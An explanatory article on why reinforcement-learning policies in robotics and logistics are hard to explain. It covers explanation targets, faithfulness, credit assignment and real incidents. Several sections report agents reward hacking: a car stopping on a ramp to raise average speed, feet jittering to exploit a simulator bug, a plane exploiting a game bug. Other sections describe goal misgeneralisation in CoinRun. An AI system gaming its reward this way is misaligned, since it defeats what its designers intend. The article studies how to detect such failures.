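# Why reinforcement learning policies in robotics and logistics are hard to explain

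## What a learned policy is and what it means to explain one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring a higher total. According to *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to the subject, researchers have used this method to train robots, in simulation and on real hardware, and programs that play Go and the video game Dota. Engineers choose how to score the results, but training produces the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does, so they may be as puzzled as anyone else by a particular left turn. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to find the reasons for such actions.

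### A robot and two aisles

A robot stands at a junction in a warehouse with a parcel to deliver. The robot is the *agent*, and the warehouse, including everything else that moves in it, is the *environment*. A complete description of the warehouse at one moment is its *state*, and the part that the robot's sensors detect is the *observation*. A queue at the far end of aisle A is part of the state, but it isn't part of the observation if the sensors can't detect it around the corner. The possible *actions* at the junction are to enter aisle A or aisle B. After each step the robot receives a *reward*, a number chosen by its designers. Here the reward is −1 for every step and +20 on delivery. One trip is an *episode*. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps each observation to an action, or to probabilities over actions.

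Training tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes it as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. At γ = 1 a delivery counts the same whenever it comes. At γ = 0 only the very next reward counts. In between, γ sets a rough horizon: Murphy's example is a machine that takes a step every tenth of a second, for which γ = 0.95 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead.

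The return that one particular action promises is its *Q-value*:

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The E stands for an average over everything that might happen if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

Aisle A takes 6 steps, but on 30% of trips the robot has to wait there for another 10. Aisle B takes 8 steps and is always clear. Without discounting, a clear trip through A returns 20 − 6 = 14 and a trip with a queue returns 20 − 16 = 4, so

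Q(A) = 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 4 = 11

Q(B) = 20 − 8 = 12

The robot takes aisle B, although it is longer. A supervisor who sees it pass an apparently empty aisle A may well ask why. An engineer could correctly reply that B has a Q-value of 12 and A has a Q-value of 11, but that answer would be of almost no use to the supervisor. Each Q-value combines the delivery bonus, the penalty for each step, the chance of a queue and the length of the queue into one number, and nobody can work out from that number how much each factor contributed. For example, aisle A would also have a Q-value of 11 if it never had a queue but took 9 steps.

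The robot's choice depends on the warehouse and on γ, a setting in the training software. Suppose the designers set γ to 0.8, and the delivery bonus arrives with the last step. The bonus now loses a fifth of its value with each step of delay, which favours risking the short aisle. Q(A) is about 0.76 and Q(B) about 0.03, so the robot takes A, although the queues are as frequent as before and only γ has changed.

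Many training methods also use the *advantage* of an action, which is its Q-value minus the return the agent can expect if it follows its policy. If an untrained robot picks each aisle with equal probability, its expected return on an undiscounted trip is 11.5, so aisle A has an advantage of −0.5 and aisle B has one of +0.5.

### How a network comes to hold a policy

A table with two entries would be enough for one junction and two aisles. A real robot may receive camera images, distances and joint angles in more combinations than any table could list, so engineers use a neural network instead. This network is a long arithmetic formula. It multiplies the input numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple curved function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer, which repeats the process. The last layer gives one score per action, and a final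 step converts the scores into probabilities. The policy is this formula with its weights filled in.

OpenAI gives the example of a small network with two inner layers of 64 units each. For a robot with ten input numbers and two possible actions, such a network would have 4,994 adjustable numbers. No engineer assigns any of them a meaning such as "risk of a queue".

Training sets the network's weights, broadly in one of two ways. In value-based methods, the network learns to estimate Q-values, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. In policy-based methods, the algorithm adjusts the weights directly to raise the expected return, as OpenAI's *Part 3* explains. In the version that uses advantages, this makes actions that turn out better than expected more probable and the others less probable.

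One of the simplest rules in Murphy moves an estimate a fraction of the distance towards each new return. Say the current estimate for aisle A is 10 and the fraction is one tenth. A clear trip returns 14, and the estimate rises to 10.4. The next trip meets a queue and returns 4, and the estimate falls to 9.76. Over many trips it settles around 11. The estimate reflects every queue but doesn't record them individually, and the software can discard the trips once it has used them. In a network, the same small corrections change thousands of weights that are also used for every other junction in the building.

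### Six questions inside one

The question "Why aisle B?" about the robot's detour has a different answer for each thing a method may set out to explain. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) pools the categories of three earlier surveys into five such *explanation targets*: an action, a trajectory (one episode), a policy, an objective, and the learning process. It argues for a sixth, behaviour, meaning a pattern of action that recurs across many episodes.

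| Target | The question | An answer for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did it enter aisle B just now? | Aisle A carries a 30% risk of a 10-step wait, which outweighs the 2 steps it saves. |
| Episode | What decided how this trip went? | The choice at the junction. After it, 8 steps were certain. |
| Behaviour | Why does it keep avoiding aisle A? | Queues during training made entering A less probable, and no observation at the junction reverses that. |
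| Policy | How does it choose routes in general? | It takes the route with the fewest steps on average, waits included. |
| Objective | What is it optimising? | Deliveries, less a charge for each step. Distance as such costs nothing. |
| Learning history | How did it come to prefer B? | Its first trips through A happened to be clear; later queues pulled the estimate for A below 12. |

The last answer assumes one possible course of training. Another robot could learn the same policy through different training, and its answer in that row would then differ, while the other five would stay the same.

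A good explanation of one target can miss another. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that answers a tenth of all requests with the same song. The song is a reasonable choice on any single occasion, so no single action needs explaining. The fault is in the pattern, which they propose to capture with a function that scores how strongly a policy shows it. Explaining the whole policy would take in unrelated behavior, since a warehouse robot's policy, for example, also covers stacking boxes and scanning barcodes.

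Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, also list the learning algorithm and the environment, including how the designers set up the task, as things that may need explaining. In the two-aisle example, the task setup is arguably the most useful thing to explain. The robot takes B because it cannot see into A. With a camera that showed the queue, it could take A on the 70% of trips when A is clear and B on the rest, for an expected return of 13.4. A supervisor who learns about the missing view might buy a camera, while one who learns only about the 30% risk might repaint the floor or reroute the forklifts.

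### Why this rather than that

Even when the target of the explanation is fixed, a why-question usually implies an alternative that it doesn't state. Philosophers and psychologists call a question of the form "why this rather than that?" *contrastive*. What happened is the *fact*, and the alternative the questioner has in mind is the *foil*. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a woman who opens a door. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot would explain either action.

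The explanation for the robot's detour also depends on the foil. The robot takes aisle B rather than aisle A because A has queues. It takes B rather than waiting at the junction because waiting incurs a penalty of 1 per step and never earns the reward of 20. Aisle B leads to the delivery point, but so does aisle A, so that fact doesn't explain why the robot chooses B over A. The philosopher Peter Lipton's test, as Rachum and colleagues report it, requires a cause that is present in the history of the fact and absent from that of the foil.

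A contrastive explanation covers only why the agent took one action rather than another, so it can contain less, but it requires knowing the other action, called the foil. Dazeley and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* that any action the agent did not take can be the foil, and that the methods they reviewed assume either that there is only one alternative or that the user will name it. This hardly matters when there are two aisles to choose from, but with hundreds of routes the system has to guess what the supervisor expected, or ask.

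A foil can also be a whole route. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) let a user ask an agent in a small grid world why it goes up and then right, instead of right as far as the wall and then up. Whatever the foil, the agent had learned from coordinates, a few facts about neighbouring squares and numerical rewards, which make poor reasons for a human listener. The researchers had to translate them into terms such as "next to the monster" or "in the forest".

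They also showed 82 people pairs of sample explanations and asked which helped more. Participants tended to prefer explanations of the agent's strategy to explanations of a single move. This is weak evidence for policy-level explanation in general, because it records what people liked, and because the researchers suspect that the best single move was already obvious in such a simple world.

### What a sequence adds

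Much of the work on explaining machine learning developed around classifiers, which are programs that label an input. When a classifier labels a photograph "pallet", that label has no effect on the next photograph. A common way to explain the label is to mark the parts of the photograph that most influenced it.

The same technique runs on a policy network without difficulty. At the junction, it might mark the opening of aisle B. But, as Baier and colleagues argue, a list of influential inputs leaves out how the action serves the agent's longer-term objective and how the agent would deal with the consequences. The agent takes the detour because a queue may form several steps later, and the technique cannot mark that queue because it is not in the input.

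An explanation of a sequence therefore has to cover states that have not happened yet, and often the few events that determined the outcome of a whole trip. Unexpected events during execution make this harder. If a forklift drops its load in aisle B, which never happened in training, and the robot backs out and tries aisle A, the supervisor will want to know about both an event outside the system's model and the change of course. It is also unclear whether the explanation should come before the robot moves, while it is reversing, or at the end of the shift. Baier and colleagues add that people more readily ascribe intentions to systems that act over time, so an explanation may have to be phrased in terms of goals and beliefs, which may or may not describe what the network computes.

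Few papers explain sequences of interactions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain sequences. The pooled table in Rachum and colleagues similarly lists 192 papers on policies, 105 on actions and 11 on trajectories, along with 17 on learning and 3 on objectives. Saulières suspects that the field was influenced by work on classifiers, where researchers explain either one decision or the whole model and there is no sequence to explain.

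The count uses a selection of papers that stops at 2024, and its policy group is broad. About half of that group consists of policies in a readable form, such as decision trees, which Saulières classifies under "policy" although they also explain each single action. Neither limitation can account for such a large shortage of work on sequences.

### True reasons and convincing ones

An engineer can restrict a policy from the start to a form that people can follow (readability by design), or train whatever performs best and explain it afterwards (*post hoc* explanation). A readable policy for the junction might be to take B if more than 20% of recent trips through A met a queue. Anyone can check the robot against that rule, but to understand why the threshold is 20%, they have to go back to the task. A 20% risk of a 10-step wait brings the average trip through A to 8 steps, exactly the length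 of B.

Post hoc explanations raise a different worry, which is that they may not give the real cause of an action. Suppose the robot has a screen that reads "Avoiding congestion in aisle A", and the messages come from a second program trained on human drivers' remarks about their own detours. The message is *plausible* because it convinces people, but it is *faithful* only if congestion actually caused the action. The network may instead be responding to a strip of yellow tape that lay at the entrance to aisle B throughout training.

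Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for programs that process language, but it does not depend on language. In their example, a judge reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it can convince the judge when the judge should distrust it.

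Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. User studies are already scarce in this field (55 of the 238 papers in Saulières's core set include one), and even a successful study may not show that an explanation is faithful.

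Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models that are supposedly readable by design. Researchers had treated attention, a component that weights the parts of an input, as showing how a model reasons, until later experiments cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that complete faithfulness is unachievable, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs.

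For the robot, a first test is to move the tape. If the robot follows it into the wrong aisle, the message on the screen was false. The queues acted on the robot during training, so to find out whether they were the reason it uses aisle B, an engineer would have to train it again with aisle A clear. If the engineer only cleared aisle A for good and the trained robot kept using B, that would not rule out the queues, because fixed weights cannot respond to a change that the sensors do not register.

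## How a reward produces strategies nobody expected

People mostly ask for an explanation when a robot does something its designers did not intend. The designers chose the reward, but they can't always predict the policy from it because a reward leaves much of the behaviour open. Even a task with only a few numbers in it can go wrong.

### A robot that never leaves its dock

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 20 for a delivery and pays 1 for each of the six moves on the way. Waiting is free. On 30% of trips the robot bumps into something, which doesn't prevent the delivery but costs a penalty that the designers have to choose. Without discounting, the trip is worth

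20 − 6 − 0.3 × (collision penalty)

and staying at the dock is worth 0. The designers worry about collisions and set the penalty to 50. The trip is now worth 14 − 15 = −1, so a robot that maximises its return parks for good. With a penalty of 40 the trip would be worth 14 − 12 = +2, and the robot would drive. The change comes at a penalty of about 46.7, a figure that nobody would notice without doing the sum.

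The designers wanted a robot that delivers parcels carefully, but part of that goal is lost at each step in producing a policy. First, they assign numbers to only a few events, and anything without a number, such as a customer's annoyance at a missing parcel, has no effect on training. The return then adds up these numbers, so one collision cancels out two and a half deliveries, whether or not anyone intended that ratio. Finally, the training algorithm searches for any policy with a higher total, with no description of a working warehouse to check the result against.

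Very different policies can also have the same total. If the robot crawls, it makes twelve half-length moves that cost 1 each, with a 15% risk of collision. With the penalty at 40, crawling is worth 20 − 12 − 6 = 2, the same as driving. The reward gives no reason to prefer a robot that hits something on 15% of its trips to one that hits something on 30%, so chance factors in training, such as the random starting weights, will determine which one the warehouse gets. With the penalty at 50, crawling is worth +0.5, so a robot with a slow gear would go out and deliver, while a robot without one would stay parked under the same reward.

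An obvious fix is to subtract 1 from the reward for each step of waiting. Parking for a hundred steps then scores −100, so even the robot without a slow gear will make a trip worth −1, but it will again hit something on 30% of its trips.

A robot may stay parked because it hasn't finished learning, even if the reward is sound. *Act to Reason* (2021) describes a simulation of drivers merging onto a highway. Agents that had stopped for traffic sometimes stayed on the ramp after the traffic started moving again, even though the reward penalized this. They were stuck with a poor policy until the random moves used in training got them out of it. An engineer can check for this by calculating the returns for making the trip and for staying parked. If the trip is worth +2, more than staying at the dock, and the robot still stays, it hasn't finished learning.

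When training has worked, a surprising strategy may come from a flawed reward, a simulator fault, a goal that fits the training environment but fails elsewhere, or a good idea that people had missed.

### Fast traffic and a stuck car

A reward is *misspecified* if maximising it produces something other than what the designers want, and an agent that exploits this mismatch is *reward hacking*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook that treats reward hacking as an everyday engineering problem, describes a drone rewarded for coverage that may hover near its users while its battery drains to a dangerous level.

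Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt deliberately produced such failures in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents on a *proxy reward* and scored them by a separate *true reward*, in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and an Atari game. In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp. Software that imitates human drivers controls most of them, and the policy sets the acceleration of the rest. For each car it controls, the policy receives the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The true reward favoured short journey times, while the proxy favoured a similar-sounding measure, high average speed.

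Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway a little. Larger networks stopped their car on the ramp and left it there. This increased the proxy reward, the average speed of all the cars, even though the stopped car's passengers would never arrive. In a hypothetical example, if one car joins nineteen others and all twenty then drive at 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If it stays on the ramp and the other nineteen drive at 28, the average over all twenty is 26.6.

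Pan and colleagues tried nine proxy rewards. With five of them, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those cases the behaviour changed suddenly above a certain size. An engineer who understands how a small network responds to a reward may therefore know little about how a larger one will respond. Checking that the proxy and the true reward are correlated is not enough either. Across recorded runs, the correlation was positive in most cases, even where the agent was hacking the reward, and it was negative only in the merging task with average speed as its proxy.

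These rewards were wrong in different ways. The dock robot's reward included the right quantities, collisions and deliveries, but in the wrong proportions, which Pan and colleagues call misweighting. Average speed is the wrong measure of congestion. Even with the right measure, a city that monitored only its highways would cover too small an area and could push traffic jams into side streets.

In a driving experiment from March 2026, collisions were too cheap. Rachum and colleagues trained a car on a simulated four-lane highway with the reward

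r = −1 (if the car crashes) + 0.4 × speed + 0.1 × lane

at every step. Here speed runs from 0 at 20 metres per second to 1 at 30, and lane runs from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right. In the first million steps the car learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival score rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps the score was 0.85. Then the car learned to speed up and crashed more often, because the extra speed earned more than the crashes cost. Three steps at top speed instead of the lowest bring in 1.2, which is more than the penalty for a crash, although a crash also ends the episode and forfeits everything the car would still have earned.

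Many of the earlier cases come from games. Pan and colleagues mention a hide-and-seek simulation by Baker and colleagues (2020) in which the hiders faced no penalty for leaving the play area and learned to run away from the seekers endlessly.

### Feet that jitter

A reward can express exactly what its designers want and still pay for movements that no real robot can make. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, built a small four-legged robot and a simulation of it. The reward at each step was the distance the robot had moved in the desired direction:

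rₜ = (pₜ − pₜ₋₁) · uₜ

where p is the robot's position and u is an arrow of length 1 that points the right way. In early experiments, policies collected high rewards in the simulation by jerking the robot's feet rapidly back and forth. The simulated robot slid forward and the real one did not. There was no loophole in the formula, because the simulated robot did change its position. The error was in how the simulator computed the contact between foot and floor.

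The researchers tested for the fault without using the learned policy. They sent rapid commands directly to the simulated motors, watched whether the robot slid, and adjusted the softness and damping of the contact until it stopped sliding. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends checking for suspected simulator bugs by testing whether a scripted policy can reproduce the behaviour.

Lupu and colleagues also trained 2,304 policies in simulation, picked ten with simulated speeds between 13 and 23 centimetres per second, and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation ranked only sixth on the real robot. A simulator can therefore be good enough for training a robot to walk and still rank policies in the wrong order. An explanation of why one policy beats another in simulation may describe a difference that doesn't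 exist on the real robot.

Pan and colleagues trained agents to fly a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, rewarding them for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running.

A bad simulator and a bad reward can be hard to tell apart. Lupu and colleagues mention changing the reward as one workaround for simulator exploits. A penalty for jerky movement might have stopped the jittering without fixing the contact model.

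### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also do well on a sound reward in a sound simulator and then pursue the wrong goal in a new setting, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. The standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left end of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not favour either.

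The overall score can hide such a strategy. *CoinRun* (2023) tested an agent trained on 100,000 levels. The agent still got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, probably because the coin often lay in its path. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck. In one level, the trained agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it.

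It is less clear whether the coin has any influence on such an agent. The 2021 experiment used an invisible coin to measure how often an agent that ignored the coin would run into it by chance. The agents missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, so it had some effect on them. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. When the requests depended on the agent's internal state, they came only after the agent had made a mistake, and further analysis suggested that this state, unlike what the 2021 result might imply, did not represent the coin. Separately trained agents may differ in this respect. If Trinh and Nguyen are right about theirs, an engineer who searched its network for a mistaken representation of the coin would find no representation of it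 at all.

More varied training helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent collected coins wherever they were. The robot that follows yellow tape has the same problem as the CoinRun agent, and moving the tape throughout training would probably prevent it.

### Better than people expected

Some strategies look odd because nobody had thought of them. MIT News' *AI system keeps warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* describes a method from researchers at MIT and the technology firm Symbotic. A reinforcement learning policy gives priority to robots that are about to get stuck, and a conventional planning algorithm then instructs the robots. According to Robohub's *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly*, this raised throughput, the number of tasks completed in a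 given time, by about 25% over other methods in warehouse simulations. A worker watching a robot wait at an empty crossing would see the delay but not the benefit, which appears in another aisle. The jittering feet are a reason to confirm such a simulated gain in a real warehouse before crediting the policy with a discovery.

In the game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues expected that a reward for not shooting might conflict with the game's own score. Larger networks shot less, but they also flew more skilfully, survived longer and picked up points by passing checkpoints, so their score rose too.

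Whether a strategy counts as better also depends on what people include in the comparison. In the epidemic simulation, the policy set the level of social distancing. Larger networks tightened the rules sooner, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Someone who counts only health and the economy would call that an improvement. Pan and colleagues class it as a failure because their true reward includes the political cost of restricting people who see no sign of an outbreak. More analysis of the network would not settle that disagreement.

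### Telling the causes apart

A robot could stand at its dock for any of these reasons, and each calls for a different test.

| Cause | How it could park a robot | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward | A collision penalty of 50 makes the trip worth −1. | Work out by hand what the intended trip would earn. Parking earns more. |
| Simulator fault | The simulator registers a delivery whenever the robot rocks against the dock. | Send the same commands to a real robot, or script them without a policy. |
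| Goal that fits only the training | A lamp came on before every training trip, and the new building has no lamp. | Leave the reward alone and install a lamp. |
| Better solution | A forklift blocks the route every morning, and waiting for it to pass saves time. | Count deliveries and collisions over a whole shift. |
| Unfinished training | Early collisions made driving so improbable that the robot stopped trying it. | Work out both returns. Driving earns more, so train for longer with more random moves. |

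Most of these tests need a measure of success that is separate from the reward. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises engineers to log real task results separately from the training reward. If deliveries are up and collisions are down, the odd behaviour may need no correction. If the reward is high but deliveries are low, either the reward or the simulator is at fault, and a trial on hardware can usually show which. If the policy has learned a goal that fits only the training environment, reward and deliveries both look fine until the robot moves to the new building, where both drop.

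### Finding a strategy and giving it a name

Somebody first has to notice the strategy, but a fleet of robots can produce far more recordings than anyone could watch. Researchers have therefore built tools that select what to show.

HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in 2018, selects parts of a recording automatically. Rachum and colleagues describe it as choosing the parts that pass through states where the choice of action greatly affects the outcome, measured by the gap between the actions' Q-values. At the dock, driving has a Q-value of −1 and staying has a Q-value of 0, so the gap is 1. For a robot about to meet another in a narrow aisle, braking might be worth +10 and carrying on −40, a gap of 50. The summary would show the near miss and probably leave out the parked robot, which is the failure the supervisor needs to see. The Q-values come from the designers' reward, so they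 also contain the designers' mistake.

ASQ-IT, which Amitai, Avni and Amir published in 2024, lets users choose which episodes to watch. The user describes how an episode should start and end and what should be true in between, and the software plays back every recording that matches. On a simulated highway, for example, a user can ask for cases in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle and ends in lane 4. A warehouse supervisor could ask for episodes that start and end with the same parcel at the dock, but to think of that query, the supervisor must already suspect that robots are parking. Each condition must also be strictly true or false, so the software handles "ends in lane 4" better than "drives rather close".

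Pan and colleagues tried to detect unexpected strategies automatically. Their detectors compare the action probabilities of a new policy with those of a trusted one and flag large differences. A detector's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Each of the three detectors scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. Even a perfect measure of difference would flag good new strategies as well as bad ones.

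Once someone has noticed a pattern, Rachum and colleagues propose to express it as a *behaviour measure*, which is any function

m : Π → ℝ

where Π is the set of possible policies and ℝ is the set of real numbers. A higher number means a stronger behaviour. The idea draws on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom being a smoker meant being likely to fill, light and draw on a pipe in certain conditions. Besides recurring across episodes, a behaviour in this sense comes in degrees and applies only in some situations.

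Their measure for tailgating is

m(π) = average over D of [1 − π(slower | o)]

Here D is a fixed collection of observations in which another vehicle is close ahead, and π(slower | o) is the probability that the policy slows down when it receives observation o. If D contains four observations, and the probabilities of slowing down are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the terms in brackets are 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, so m(π) = 0.5. If retraining raised all four probabilities to 0.9, m(π) would fall to 0.1.

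The calculation uses only the policy's probabilities, so engineers can get the score without counting crashes or running the simulator. They can also calculate how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the score. For the speeding car on the simulated highway, Rachum and colleagues built a collision measure from six observations, each taken two steps before a crash. It averages the probabilities of the moves that led to those crashes, which were turning left, turning right or speeding up.

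A measure can also be contrastive. In CoinRun, one could take the probability that the agent goes right when the coin is on the right and subtract the probability that it goes right when the coin is on the left, with everything else equal. The result is 0 for an agent that ignores the coin.

Rachum and colleagues use the measure to pose a question, "why is m(π) high?", and did not test any method of answering it. They discuss how researchers could adapt three existing methods, one of which traces a behaviour to training data. Another looks for the smallest change to a policy that would bring the measure to a chosen level m*, by minimising

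|m(π) − m*| + k × D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The second term measures how far the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of the original policy π₀, and k sets how much that distance counts. The search might show, for example, that the car would rarely crash if it slowed down when another vehicle was close ahead and otherwise drove as before. Rachum and colleagues concede that several equally small changes may exist and that the search may return any of them.

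Choosing the observations is harder than the tailgating example suggests. Suppose overtaking is measured by whether the car changes lanes when it is 20 metres behind another vehicle. A policy that waits until 10 metres gets a misleadingly low score, even if it overtakes just as often. A policy may also respond senselessly to observations it never encounters in practice, and a measure that includes them would record behaviour that never occurs.

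### A fire and a recall

Rachum and colleagues motivate their proposal with real failures, including robotaxis that braked hard near cyclists and a fire that warehouse robots started. But neither the companies nor the US regulator has publicly established that reinforcement learning produced the controllers.

A fire broke out on 16 July 2021 at a warehouse in Erith, London, that belongs to the online grocer Ocado. The fire brigade sent 15 engines and around 100 firefighters, according to *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* (Bateman, 2021). Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributed the fire to a collision of three robots on the storage grid and put the damage at less than 1% of the grid, but gave no reason for the collision.

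Paul Clarke, then Ocado's technology chief, had described the controller ten months earlier in Ingenia's *Hives of activity*. A central "machine learning-based system" planned the robots' moves, and each robot needed clearance before it could move to a new location. Machine learning covers many methods besides reinforcement learning. Ocado Group's *Our technology* names deep reinforcement learning as part of the technology for picking and packing, but mentions only an AI "air traffic" control system for the robots on the grid.

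Rachum and colleagues also write that people had observed the robots to "play chicken", and they treat this as an unwanted behaviour that needs explaining. The phrase comes from Ocado, which an article in the AI Incident Database quotes as telling CNN that "we basically play chicken with them", meaning that the robots head for each other and divert at the last moment. That sounds like how Ocado meant the fleet to run. If so, the engineers designed the behaviour, and searching the training data for its origin would be a waste of time.

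Zoox, Amazon's self-driving unit, recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 because they could brake unnecessarily hard. Claims Journal (2025) reported that one condition for the fault was a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk. According to a chronology Zoox gave NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a Zoox vehicle in Las Vegas braked too hard for a cyclist beside it in April 2024, and a motorcycle that was apparently trying to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, the software wrongly predicted a collision as a motorcycle came up quickly from behind, and the motorcycle ran into the braking vehicle. Both vehicles were converted test cars with safety drivers on board, and Zoox told NHTSA that its driverless robotaxis had never shown the fault. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions,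 three of them with injuries. NHTSA closed the investigation after Zoox updated the software.

Neither Zoox's chronology nor the regulator's summary covers how Zoox trained the software. Zoox does work on reinforcement learning. A job advertisement, *Manager, ML Planner*, describes a team that uses it at large scale, partly to influence on-board decisions. Lux Capital's *Software Engineer* advertises a job developing reinforcement learning models to generate driving plans. Neither advertisement shows what software the recalled vehicles were running.

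The San Francisco braking may have started outside the part of the software that chooses actions. Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* describes a separate stage that predicts what other road users will do over roughly the next 8 seconds and passes the predictions to a planner. If that stage predicted a collision that was never going to happen, even a faultless planner would have braked, and engineers who examined only the planner's reward would have found nothing wrong.

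## Credit assignment, or which earlier action mattered

A reward scores an outcome, and the training algorithm must then estimate which earlier actions caused it. When a warehouse robot runs out of power in the afternoon, the mistake was probably driving past the charger that morning, even though hundreds of harmless moves happened much closer to the breakdown. In 1961 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky posed the problem of dividing the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it, which researchers still call the *credit assignment problem*. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) collects later definitions and finds that they agree with Minsky's in words but lead to quite different formulas.

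Successful training does not guarantee a reliable record of which decision mattered, which is what a supervisor wants to know. Training can produce a good policy even when the credit it assigns to many single actions is wrong, and it usually deletes the credit after using it.

### What a delivery is worth 500 steps earlier

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 20 for a delivery, −1 for stopping at the charger, and 0 for every other step. The delivery comes 500 steps after the charging stop and would be impossible without it. Ordinary training credits each action with the discounted return that follows it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps later is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and one 500 steps later by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007.

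The delivery therefore adds only about 0.13 to the credit for charging. It adds about 19, roughly 145 times as much, to the credit for a pointless swerve five steps before the delivery. The formula accounts for the delay but not for whether the action made any difference. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this kind of credit *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, after the fallacy that whatever follows an action was caused by it.

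Over many trips the swerve loses its undeserved credit, because trips without it end in the same delivery. But a robot that maximises this discounted return will skip the charger however long it trains, because the delivery is worth only 0.13 at that point, less than the 1 it loses by stopping. At a discount factor of 0.999 the delivery would be worth about 12 at the charger, and the robot would stop there. But random events hundreds of steps away would also count for more, making the returns noisier and learning slower.

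Most algorithms don't wait for the whole return. They *bootstrap*, which means that they correct one estimate with the help of the next one. The correction depends on the *temporal-difference error*:

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action. If δ is positive, the step went better than estimated, and the algorithm raises Q(s, a) by a fraction of δ. Suppose all the estimates start at 0. The first delivery changes only the estimate for the last step, and the second also changes the estimate for the step before that. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the estimate for charging doesn't change until about the 500th delivery. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the number of updates needed to correct such estimates can grow exponentially with the delay.

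Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, combines both approaches. It estimates an action's advantage by adding up the temporal-difference errors that follow it, multiplying the error k steps later by (γλ)ᵏ, where λ is another setting between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.95, a common choice, an error 100 steps later has a weight of about 0.002. PPO therefore depends almost entirely on already having accurate value estimates to credit an action for effects further away than that.

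### Delay, many routes and little influence

Pignatelli and colleagues sort the obstacles to credit assignment into delayed effects, transpositions and a lack of action influence.

An early action can affect a later outcome in two ways. It may help only if the right actions follow, as when a robot fetches a key that it must later use to open a cage. Or it may determine the outcome regardless of what follows. If a robot loads a parcel with the label facing down, the scanner at the exit will reject it 300 steps later whatever route the robot takes. A method that favours recent actions will attribute the rejection to the last turn before the scanner.

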